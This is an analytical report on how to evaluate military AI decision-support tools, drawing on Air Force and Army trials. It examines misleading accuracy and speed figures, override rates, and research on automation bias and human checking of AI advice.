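Suppose that each of the six companies' tools had an 80 per cent chance of producing a valid plan each time, and that judges scored 20 plans from each. (The public reports don't give the real number of plans per tool.) Each tool would produce 16 valid plans on average, but scores would vary by chance. Any one tool has about a 93 per cent chance of scoring 18 or fewer. The chance that all six do is 0.93⁶, or about 65 per cent, so there is about a 35 per cent chance that at least one scores 19 or 20. On average, the top score would be about 91 per cent, even though all the tools were equally good. Adding the military team's tool would barely change this.

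Luck probably doesn't account for most of the real result. In the illustration, the best tool would need all 20 plans right to reach 97 per cent, since 19 out of 20 is only 95 per cent, and it would do that only about 7 times in 100. The judges also seem to have scored more than 20 plans, which would reduce the effect of luck. If the 97 per cent is a simple share rounded to the nearest whole number, they must have scored at least 29 of that tool's plans, because no smaller number produces that figure.

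The comparison was also uneven because it compared the best tool with people in general. If six crews had each had a true rate of 48 per cent and 20 plans scored, the best crew would, by chance, have averaged about 62 per cent. Comparing the best tool with the best crew would then shrink the gap from 49 points to 35, which is still large.

It's reasonable for the Air Force to focus on the best tool if that is the only one it would buy. It should then test that tool on new problems, allow no further changes and report the second score. It should also find out how much of the tool's lead came from the developers' work on the briefing documents, because someone would have to repeat that work whenever the weapons or the data changed.

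### MASH and the sprint that followed

The Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH) linked the three decisions. Each simulation used three tools from different companies, connected by software from the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*.

Good scores on single decisions are not enough to show that a whole sequence works, because errors can accumulate when tools are linked. If three tools are each right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be right in about 91 per cent of cases. With one such tool for each of the 13 battle-management decisions, the figure would fall to about 67 per cent, unless people or later tools caught the mistakes.

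Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that the operators acted as expert evaluators while the developers sat directly behind them. The volume and quality of the plans rose in the second week. That shows the value of quick feedback, but the operators had spent days helping to improve the tool, so they were not the most neutral judges of it.

The most specific public result is an account by Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager. Sochia's team had needed 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking. A week later, using the tool, the team completed five or six in about the same time, or one every 8 to 12 minutes. Unlike the 97 per cent figure, this account covers work that people completed with the software. But it is one officer's impression of one team, which had an extra week of practice by then. Sochia called the tool's options accurate but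 gave no measure of whether the five or six completed taskings were as good as the earlier one. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way and that the early trends resembled those of the previous sprints.

The Air Force announced on 8 September 2026 that another two-week sprint had ended (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). A member of the Space Force led the crew. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) reports that this time the laboratory's software measured both the baseline runs and the runs with the companies' tools, and immediately showed the results to operators and developers. Those measurements could support the comparison missing from the third sprint's published results, but the Air Force released no performance figures.

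Elizabeth Frost, who led the sprint for the laboratory, said that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources, but she gave no workload scores. Ohlund said that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. For those problems, a count of valid plans will be an even poorer measure of quality than it was in 2025, and evaluators will need some way to rank the plans.

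### What the trials establish, and the missing data

The sprints are good evidence that in two weeks or less, small teams can write software that proposes weapons and plans in seconds. Battle managers needed little training to use the tools in the first sprint. In the third sprint, at least one tool could draft mostly workable plans for unfamiliar problems when given carefully prepared data. That would help an officer who has to combine ships, satellites and jammers without having trained with them.

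The published results don't show that battle managers make better decisions with the tools, but the Air Force may already have the data to find out. The Department of War reports that the final demonstrations in the second sprint compared people alone with people using the tools, and measured speed, quantity and quality. The most useful data to release would be the quality scores from those runs and the time from each problem's appearance to a person's final decision. The Air Force Research Laboratory does not appear to have published a technical paper on any of the sprints.

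For the third sprint, the Air Force would need to release every tool's score, the number of plans behind it and the judging criteria, which it could do without naming the companies. It should also break down the human results by problem and by operator experience. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that the operators included junior and senior people, so the comparison should be possible. If experienced battle managers did well on the airstrike and badly on the drifting ship, the 48 per cent mostly reflects unfamiliar work. If they also failed half the time on the airstrike, the case for the software is much stronger.

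## How should decision speed be measured?

A reader can't interpret a latency figure without knowing which event started the clock and which stopped it, as the conflicting speed figures from the Air Force's second sprint suggest. A phrase such as "time to decide" doesn't specify either event.

### One decision, seven timestamps

In an invented case, a drone films a missile launcher and a headquarters orders artillery to fire on it. The first column of times shows the staff working without software. In the second, software cuts the planning step from 19 minutes to 1, roughly the difference in the Air Force's third sprint. In the third, the staff also spend 5 more minutes checking the plan because they didn't write it themselves.

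| Event | Without software | With software | With software and more checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone detects the launcher | 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Report appears on a screen | 10:06 | 10:06 | 10:06 |
| Officer first looks at it | 10:14 | 10:14 | 10:14 |
| Recommended plan is ready | 10:33 | 10:15 | 10:15 |
| Staff finish checking | 10:43 | 10:25 | 10:30 |
| Commander approves | 10:55 | 10:37 | 10:42 |
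| Order goes out | 11:00 | 10:42 | 10:47 |
| Total | 60 minutes | 42 minutes | 47 minutes |

The software cuts the total time by 30 per cent, or by 22 per cent with the extra checking. With that checking included, the supplier could accurately report a cut of 95 per cent by timing the work from the officer's first look to the finished plan. The headquarters could report a cut of 22 per cent by timing it from detection to order. The commander's staff could time the interval from the finished plan to the approval, which has grown from 22 minutes to 27, and report that deciding now takes 23 per cent longer.

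Speeding up one step can shorten the whole chain by at most that step's share of the total time. Planning takes 19 of the 60 minutes, so even instant planning would cut the total by less than 32 per cent. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The gain is smaller still if steps overlap. If the staff spent 15 minutes clearing the airspace while they planned, cutting planning to 1 minute would save only 4 minutes, because clearing the airspace would still take 15.

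Computers can log most of these events, but their clocks have to be synchronized. If two clocks differ by 10 seconds, a 20-second interval measured between them could be wrong by half. The officer's first look is harder to record, because a message can be open on a screen while nobody reads it. An observer or an eye tracker can help identify when the officer first looks.

### What the Army's exercises timed

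Project Convergence is a series of US Army experiments, begun in 2020, that connect sensors, software and weapons. Its best-known result is a cut in response time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. According to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020), this was the time from when a sensor collected data to when someone ordered a weapon to engage. It depended on the quality of the network and the number of relays. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, gave a similar figure in Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, but he counted the time until the artillery opened fire.

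Neither figure includes the shell's flight time. In one demonstration, a cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away. Even if the shell averaged a kilometre per second, its flight would last 40 seconds, so if it took 20 seconds to give the order, the total time to impact would be at least a minute.

In CSIS's *Project Convergence*, a transcript from the Washington think tank, Lieutenant General James Richardson said that soldiers at the National Training Center took an average of 14 minutes from seeing a target to putting rounds on it, which includes the rounds' flight time. After the 2021 exercise, he said, the Army had that "down to seconds". If that figure also includes flight time, it can hardly apply to long-range artillery. The 14 minutes also came from mock battles against an opposing force, so part of the difference may be due to the setting.

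Measurements of decision speed can also miss delays that occur before the clock starts. Gary Lambert, who led the data analysis in 2021, told CSIS that the team had concentrated on the path from satellite to weapon and was "kind of forgetting" how hard it is to get a satellite into position. A force may have to wait for one to pass overhead again.

Fox News reported the 2020 result as a fall from "as much as" 20 minutes to "as little as" 20 seconds in some cases. This compares the slowest old time with the fastest new one, and it would be true even if the old times ran from 5 to 20 minutes and the new ones from 20 seconds to 10 minutes.

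Some of the gains had little to do with AI. In Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024), Army adviser Alex Miller partly credited simpler procedures. Soldiers classified less information as secret, so they could send it to allies without routing it through a person, and they replaced PowerPoint slides with a shared task board. A comparison crew without AI could have made both changes.

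The Army has since moved on to Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which combines data from many older systems. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a battalion commander said that a three-gun platoon took about 10 minutes or less to set up and align its guns. This is the time taken to prepare to fire, so it doesn't measure decision speed. The division also controlled the airspace over its range and left the harder problem of clearing shared airspace to a later exercise.

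NGC2's largest trial came in July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) reports that the system shortened the "digital kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, but gives no times. In the U.S. Army's *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6*, an officer says that the exercise let the Army evaluate how quickly data moves across the network. In the launcher example, that measure would mainly cover the 6 minutes between detection and display. *Surging Ahead with Speed to Meet Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2)*, the supplier Lockheed Martin's account of its own product, describes a cut "from minutes to seconds" in a related exercise.

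### Throughput and queues

Throughput can rise without any single decision getting faster, because two crews working side by side make twice as many decisions in an hour as one crew.

Faster recommendations can make each decision slower. An officer who needs 3 minutes to check and approve a recommended target can handle 20 an hour. That officer can keep up with a staff that produces 15 an hour, but software that produces 30 adds 10 to the backlog every hour. After two hours, 20 are waiting, and the newest will wait an hour for review. Throughput has risen by a third, from 15 to 20 an hour, but many of the targets will have moved by the time the officer reviews them.

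Queues also form when the officer can keep up on average, because targets tend to appear in bunches. In a simple textbook model, with random arrivals and checking times that vary widely, the average wait is

wait = average checking time × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of the officer's time in use. At 15 recommendations an hour, *u* is 0.75 and the average wait is 9 minutes. At 18 an hour, *u* is 0.9 and the wait is 27 minutes. A 20 per cent increase in recommendations has tripled the delay. A trial that presents one target at a time can't reveal this, so evaluators should include bursts of targets and record how many are waiting.

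A second approving officer would raise the limit to 40 an hour. Cutting each check from 3 minutes to 2 would raise it to 30 without more staff, which is why a growing queue creates pressure to shorten checks.

High throughput can also waste ammunition. Colonel Toby Magsig, who directed the 2021 exercise, told CSIS that the services had no standard message for reporting that a target was already destroyed. An algorithm could therefore keep directing fire at a destroyed target until the ammunition ran out.

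### Decisions that come late or never

The median is the middle value when evaluators sort the decision times, and it shows how long a typical decision took. A few slow decisions raise the mean but barely affect the median. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, one set of responses had a median time of 2 seconds and a mean of 3 seconds.

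In combat, the slow decisions may be the ones that matter. For example, suppose a crew faces 100 targets, each of which will escape after 10 minutes. Without the tool, the crew decides on each target in about 8 minutes, and none escape. With the tool, it decides on 85 targets in 1 minute each, takes 15 minutes each for another 10 because the network fails, and never decides on the last 5. The median time for completed decisions falls from 8 minutes to 1, and the mean falls to about 2.5, but 15 targets escape. The time by which 90 per cent of all cases had a decision rises from 8 minutes to 15. Evaluators should therefore report this time and the share of cases that missed the deadline, along with the median.

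Evaluators can't count missing decisions from the software's log alone. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that some soldiers in the July 2026 exercise temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2, while others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. The log has no entry for a decision made on a whiteboard, or for one that nobody made because a tablet was down. Evaluators need to use the scenario to make a separate list of every case that called for a decision.

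Evaluators should also count failed attempts. Roque (2020) reports multiple misfires during the 2020 demonstration, and a failed engagement may have no stop time to include in an average. If a trial ends when a decision has been pending for 12 minutes, evaluators should record "more than 12 minutes" rather than leave the entry blank. They should also time deliberate decisions to hold fire.

Results under jamming or network failure should be reported separately. In 2021, the Army ran each scenario for about a week and deliberately degraded the network on Fridays. A commander would learn little about either condition from an average that combined Fridays with the other days.

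### Speed against accuracy

A crew can nearly always go faster by checking less. To find out whether a tool does more than hurry people, evaluators can give crews similar cases under several time limits, assigned at random. They then plot the time limit on the horizontal axis and the share of all cases answered correctly within it on the vertical. Late and missing answers count as failures. Here are some invented results:

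| Time limit | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 62% | 70% |
| 20 seconds | 74% | 77% |
| 40 seconds | 80% | 79% |

This tool helps when time is short and makes almost no difference to a crew with 40 seconds. Without the tool, the crew's accuracy falls by 18 points when the time limit drops from 40 seconds to 10. With the tool, accuracy at 10 seconds is only 10 points below the unaided crew's accuracy at 40, so the tool adds 8 points at the 10-second limit. Comparing only the unaided crew at 40 seconds with the aided crew at 10 would show a fourfold gain in speed and a 10-point loss of accuracy, even though the crew could decide that fast without the tool.

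Evaluators have to set the time limits themselves because people choose to spend longer on hard cases, which can make slow work look inaccurate. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* reports that people who took longer after seeing advice changed their answers more, but it cautions against treating the extra time as the cause, since changing an answer takes time.

A longer pause does not prove that someone checked the AI's advice well. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes deliberated for longer but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the most persuasive AI explanations made people much slower without meaningfully changing their accuracy.

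### When the advice arrives

The timing of advice may affect which errors people make. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), funded by the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, tested this. Seventeen people watched a dim virtual landscape from a simulated drone and classified objects as targets or non-targets. A marker appeared over each object, and its colour showed the AI's judgement. People had 2.5 seconds from the marker's appearance to press a button, and later answers counted as misses.

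In half the blocks of trials, the AI's judgement appeared at once and was right 78 per cent of the time. In the others, it arrived 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later and was right 90 per cent of the time.

| | Instant AI | Delayed AI |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice led to "blind compliance", while the delay gave people time to form their own view. But the delayed AI was also more reliable, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of reliability. The result still suggests that timing mattered, because people caught fewer of the instant AI's errors, whereas noticing its lower reliability should have led them to catch more. The delay also let people answer before any advice appeared, so some of their answers may have been unaided.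 A cleaner experiment would test instant and delayed advice at both levels of reliability, and record whether the advice was visible when each person answered.

If the AI performed at its programmed rates, people's overall accuracy was about 79 per cent with the instant AI, barely above what that AI would achieve alone. With the delayed AI it was about 87 per cent, which is lower than the delayed AI's own accuracy.

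The researchers also simulated teams of eight by combining individual answers. When the AI was wrong, these teams reached 74 per cent accuracy with instant advice and 100 per cent with delayed advice. Adding people helps less when they all follow the same wrong cue.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an earlier experiment in emergency medicine, people under time pressure answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when they saw AI advice before making a first judgement rather than after. But similar average accuracy can hide differences in errors. In the drone experiment, the large gap appeared only when the AI was wrong.

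Time pressure seems to increase reliance on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, a measure of how far people moved towards the AI's answer rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. Greater reliance would improve results if the advice were good enough. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) summarises other studies in which people relied more on AI when they had little time to look at a case before seeing the advice, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. Military evaluators should therefore log the time before and after the advice separately.

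### What a saved minute is worth

Many officers regard speed as a military result in itself. In the U.S. Army's announcement, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll says that the side that can sense a target, process the data and strike fastest wins. Richardson told CSIS that a faster crew puts more rounds on its targets and can move before the enemy fires back. Moving quickly is urgent in Ukraine, where Defense One reported that some Russian artillery crews could target a position within three minutes of spotting it. Cutting the time a gun crew needs to fire and leave from five minutes to two could therefore let it escape a strike.

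The value of a saved minute therefore depends on the deadline. If the launcher in the first example drives away after 45 minutes, the 60-minute chain is too slow, the 42-minute chain succeeds with 3 minutes to spare, and the chain with 5 minutes of extra checking fails because it takes 47 minutes. If the launcher stays for 50 minutes, the extra checking doesn't change the outcome. If it leaves after 30 minutes, all three chains fail and the 30 per cent cut makes no difference. Evaluators should estimate how long real targets stay in place and report what share of orders would arrive in time.

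The main objection is that the time saved may be taken from verification. Mackiewicz (2026) argues in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that faster threat detection forces commanders to act more quickly than experience or traditional procedures allow, and calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions. In the 2020 Army demonstration, a person approved each target, but a 20-second chain leaves that person less than 20 seconds to look at it.

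Faster software can leave more time for checking. The headquarters in the example could spend all 18 minutes saved in planning on verification and still send its order at 11:00. To find out how crews use the saved time, evaluators should separately report the time spent checking before and after crews start using the tool, along with the errors that got through.

Rewards influence that choice. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people 30 distorted images to classify with AI advice and a five-minute limit. People relied less on wrong advice when they could earn a bonus for correctly classifying, by themselves, images the AI was unsure about. A force that praises crews only for fast approvals should expect them to rely more on wrong advice.

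Crews may not correct the problem themselves, because the consequences of a poor check often come much later. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval game with advice from two AI advisers. Once a minute, they had 30 seconds to decide how to allocate aircraft. They saw their final score only at the end of each game, and after a bad result they often blamed the wrong adviser.

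## What does an override rate reveal?

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that people reject or change. Software can easily calculate it from its own log, even if nobody knows which recommendations were right. But it is weak evidence of whether people are checking the AI's advice, because rejecting a recommendation helps only when the recommendation is wrong.

A decision about a yes-or-no recommendation, such as whether an aircraft is hostile, falls into one of four cases:

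| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Following wrong advice counts as automation bias only if the person could have known it was wrong, so evaluators should separately score cases where nobody could have checked the advice.

The override rate adds together the two cases in the right-hand column:

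override rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*,

where *a* is the share of recommendations that are right, *r* is the share of right recommendations that people reject, and *w* is the share of wrong ones that they reject. A good user has a low *r* and a high *w*, but many combinations of the two produce the same override rate.

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 900 of them right, and a crew overrides 100. If all 100 overrides correct errors, the crew's final accuracy is 100 per cent. If 10 correct errors and 90 reverse right recommendations, the crew ends with 820 right answers, or 82 per cent, 8 points worse than the software alone. The override rate is 10 per cent in both cases. A crew that chose its 100 overrides at random would also score about 82 per cent, because one recommendation in ten is wrong.

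For yes-or-no questions, people improve on the software only if more than half of their overrides hit errors. The bar is higher when there are several options, because an officer who rightly rejects one weapon may pick another that is just as unsuitable. If a supplier publishes only the override rate and the accuracy of the team and of the AI alone, a reader can still work out how well people chose their overrides on yes-or-no questions:

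share of overrides that hit errors = ½ + (team accuracy − AI accuracy) ÷ (2 × override rate).

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) give the figures for this calculation in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. They asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. In one condition, people answered first and saw the AI's judgement only if it disagreed with theirs. The AI was right 92.5 per cent of the time. People overrode it in about 8.7 per cent of all decisions, correcting an error in 4.7 per cent and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 4.0 per cent. About 54 per cent of the overrides therefore corrected errors, and final accuracy was 93.2 per cent, slightly above the AI's. With the same override rate, final accuracy could have been anywhere from about 84 to 99 per cent.

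The override rate can also change without any change in people's behaviour. A crew that rejects 5 per cent of right advice and 60 per cent of wrong advice will override 16 per cent of recommendations from software that is 80 per cent accurate. If an update raises the software's accuracy to 95 per cent, the override rate falls to about 8 per cent. A commander might take the drop as a sign of growing trust, or worry that the crew has stopped checking, even though the crew still rejects right and wrong advice at the same rates.

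### Opposite failures: Vincennes and Patriot

Wrongly overriding an automated system and wrongly relying on one have both contributed to shootdowns. In 1988 the crew of the Vincennes wrongly overrode the ship's Aegis system. In 2003 US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the Patriot accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and friend-or-foe systems. They add that the established practice was to default towards the automated settings.

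Telling crews to override more often in response to the Patriot accidents would make another Vincennes more likely, unless the crews also got better at spotting errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Army and Navy air-defence incidents as one of its case studies and looks to training, design and processes for remedies.

The accidents also show why evaluators need a record of the crew's orders as well as a log of acceptances. Kahn and colleagues point out in their West Point study that standard procedures may instruct personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. When they do, the responsibility lies with senior officers rather than with an operator's automation bias, but an override log would show the same acceptance in either case.

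### What the West Point cadets did

The West Point aircraft-identification experiment is one of the few military studies to separate right advice from wrong. Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course to take part for a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the experiment. It randomly varied the source of the advice, whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. In some rounds, cadets learned that their team could not be reached, and their first answer stood.

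The comparison group was 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task. All were aged 25 or under and had attended university. These are the results for the easier rounds with AI advice:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, in rounds where the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

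The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did, a statistically significant difference. The two groups rejected right advice at almost the same rate.

The adjusted estimates in the last row are about twice as high as the simple percentages because they cover only rounds with wrong advice. The 3.9 per cent is 20 errors out of all 516 rounds, but the advice was right in about half of those, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. Dividing the 20 errors by the remaining 258 or so rounds gives about 8 per cent. The regression behind the adjusted estimates also controlled for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and trust in AI. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals were 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians.

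The 44.4 per cent probably includes many cadets whose first answer was already right. Cadets were right in 77 per cent of practice rounds. If their first answers in the scored rounds were equally accurate, about 199 of the roughly 258 rounds with correct advice needed no correction, and only about 30 of the 229 "rejections" were refusals to correct a mistake. This estimate is rough, because a small difference in the assumed accuracy would change it a lot. But it casts doubt on the paper's finding that cadets were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, since 30 refusals are not far from 20 automation-bias errors.

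Skill may also explain part of the gap between the groups. The civilians were right in only 52 per cent of practice rounds, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick with a first answer, so following the AI was less of a lapse for the civilians than for the cadets. The cadets' advantage remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

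Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Testing should make advice more credible in real life, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The result therefore shows that cadets responded to claims about testing, but not that they could recognise good advice.

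The study has other limits. Cadets are not experienced officers, and a 12-minute survey has none of the consequences of firing a missile. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common, though Kahn and colleagues argue that the samples are still comparable because the task does not depend on technical knowledge. The advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas a fielded tool should be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so cadets might follow a larger share of a reliable tool's rare errors.

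The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no warning. If the software misses a hostile aircraft and the crew does nothing, the crew has no recommendation to override and the log has no entry. Evaluators can find such errors with the same scenario-based list they need to count missing decisions.

### Studies in nine countries and in Israel

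The civilians came from a larger experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, who gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. They compared how often people changed their answers after advice with an index of their AI background, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background switched 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with more background, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as algorithm aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgement among those who know more.

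But a switching rate has the same weakness as an override rate, because it combines good changes with bad ones. The fall from 25 to 16 per cent could reflect either better judgement or stubbornness. Some evidence supports better judgement. Among people who did poorly in practice, the share of changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

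A more realistic military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a targeting system and reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) says participants were less willing to approve a strike based on the software's information than one based on a human intelligence officer's, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed this difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

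Approving the software's targets less often than the human officers' targets was a mistake only if both sets deserved approval equally often. If the software was less reliable, more caution was sensible. A follow-up could separate sensible caution from aversion to software by including targets that the evaluators know to be valid or invalid.

### What a first answer adds

Even the four-case table can mislead, because people often agree with advice that matches the answer they already had. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cautions that nobody can infer reliance from these cases. Evaluators have to look at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, so they need to record that answer before showing the advice.

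Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that use only disagreements. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas:

- relative AI reliance = the number of times people changed a wrong answer to follow right advice ÷ the number of times their first answer was wrong and the advice was right
- relative self-reliance = the number of times people kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ the number of times their first answer was right and the advice was wrong

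Take again the officer and the software that disagree about 26 of 100 aircraft, with the software right about 18 and the officer right about 8. Two officers with these first answers could both reach a final score of 86 in very different ways:

| | Trusting officer | Sceptical officer |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 12 of 18 (67%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 2 of 8 (25%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
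| Override rate | 8% | 20% |
| Final score | 86 | 86 |

The trusting officer needs practice in catching the software's errors, while the sceptical officer needs to learn when to give the software more weight. A trainer who saw only final accuracy from a trial would recommend the same training for both.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Of these, 20 recorded a first answer. However, 20 of the 22 used novices, often crowdworkers, so there is little evidence about professionals. The review also found that trust questionnaires do not necessarily show how people use advice.

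Evaluators should record people's confidence in their first answers too. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42 per cent, after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. A rejection may therefore reflect confidence in one's own answer rather than distrust of the software, and the West Point experiment could not distinguish between the two.

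### How a first answer changes behaviour

Asking people for their own answer before they see an AI's advice can make them less willing to take it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's judgements at once, and others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnoses. Recording a provisional diagnosis did not make the work take longer.

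In the face-matching experiment, Kokje and colleagues found the same caution among people who had answered first. People kept a correct first answer 84 per cent of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, and kept a wrong one 41 per cent of the time when correct advice contradicted it. Those refusals of correct advice made up only 4 per cent of all decisions, so a report on overrides has to state its denominator.

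When people saw the AI's judgement from the start, they agreed with wrong advice in 2.1 per cent of decisions, but some of them may have made the same mistake without help. When people answered first, they switched to a wrong AI answer in only 0.9 per cent of decisions. In another 1.9 per cent, they had independently made the AI's mistake and so never saw the advice. Asking first separated the errors people made after seeing the advice from those they made on their own, but it didn't reduce the total. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

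If the force plans to require a first answer from operators before showing them the advice, the trial should too, because the resulting change in behaviour is part of what it is testing. If operators will normally see the advice at once, evaluators can ask for a first answer in a randomly chosen quarter of cases. Comparing final decisions in those cases with the rest shows how much asking first changes people's use of the advice. When there are only seconds to decide, a separate crew can judge the same cases without AI. This gives a score for people working alone, but it can't show which individual decisions the advice changed.

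### Planting errors in a simulation

The more accurate the software, the harder it is to measure how often people catch its errors. If it is right 98 per cent of the time, a crew that sees 200 recommendations will see about four wrong ones. If the crew catches two of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent. Kokje and colleagues kept their AI's real accuracy in their experiment, so each participant saw only three errors in a block of 40 face pairs, and the researchers suspected that some of their comparisons had too few cases to detect a difference.

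In a simulation, evaluators can plant known errors. Making a fifth of the recommendations wrong would produce plenty of data, but crews would soon learn to distrust the tool. Spreading the errors over more crews is better. Ten crews with four errors each would provide 40 errors while keeping the error rate at 2 per cent. If the crews caught half of them, the plausible range for the catch rate would shrink to roughly 34 to 66 per cent, assuming the crews were similar.

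Planted errors should resemble the software's real ones, such as proposing an infrared-guided weapon for cloudy weather, as a tool did in the Air Force's second sprint. They should also appear in both easy and hard cases. In the naval game described by Parakh and Feigh, players had poorly trained AI advisers in the easy games and fully trained ones in the harder games, so comparing those games can't separate the effect of bad advice from that of difficulty.

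Evaluators should report the catch rate separately from the overall score, because an explanation that makes people follow advice more often will raise the overall score whenever the advice is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of decisions with appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but did not measurably help people to tell right advice from wrong. People correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

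### What the log should contain

An officer who accepts a recommendation may have checked the radar track first, read only the software's explanation, or done neither. The log should record which items the officer opened, in what order and for how long. Eye tracking can also show what the officer looked at. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured people's use of advice, explanations and underlying evidence separately. People who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations more and the evidence less. An evaluator who counted every opened panel as checking would miss that difference.

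An officer may open the evidence without it affecting the decision. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and found that people may not give an AI tool's data any weight. An officer whose decision matches the recommendation might have reached it without the tool, which is another reason to record a first answer.

The log should also include the software's stated confidence. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes fact-checkers who could see an AI's scores but still did worse than full automation. They sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true. If the scores are accurate, only one in twenty recommendations at that level is wrong, so a person needs strong contrary evidence to justify an override. At 55 per cent confidence, much weaker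 evidence is enough. Without the confidence scores, an evaluator can't tell from the override rate whether a crew overrides mostly uncertain advice or overrides at random.

For courses of action, evaluators should separate edits from rejections. Suppose that a staff accepts 60 of 100 plans unchanged, edits 30 and rejects 10. The override rate is 40 per cent if edits count as overrides and 10 per cent if they don't. If edits count, a staff that had to finish every plan, like the "80% solutions" in the Air Force's third sprint, would have an override rate of 100 per cent even if it found the tool useful. Evaluators should record what each edit changed, and have judges score the plan before and after without knowing which version is which. They should also list recommendations that nobody opened and cases in which the software acted because no one objected in time, since neither is a considered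 acceptance.

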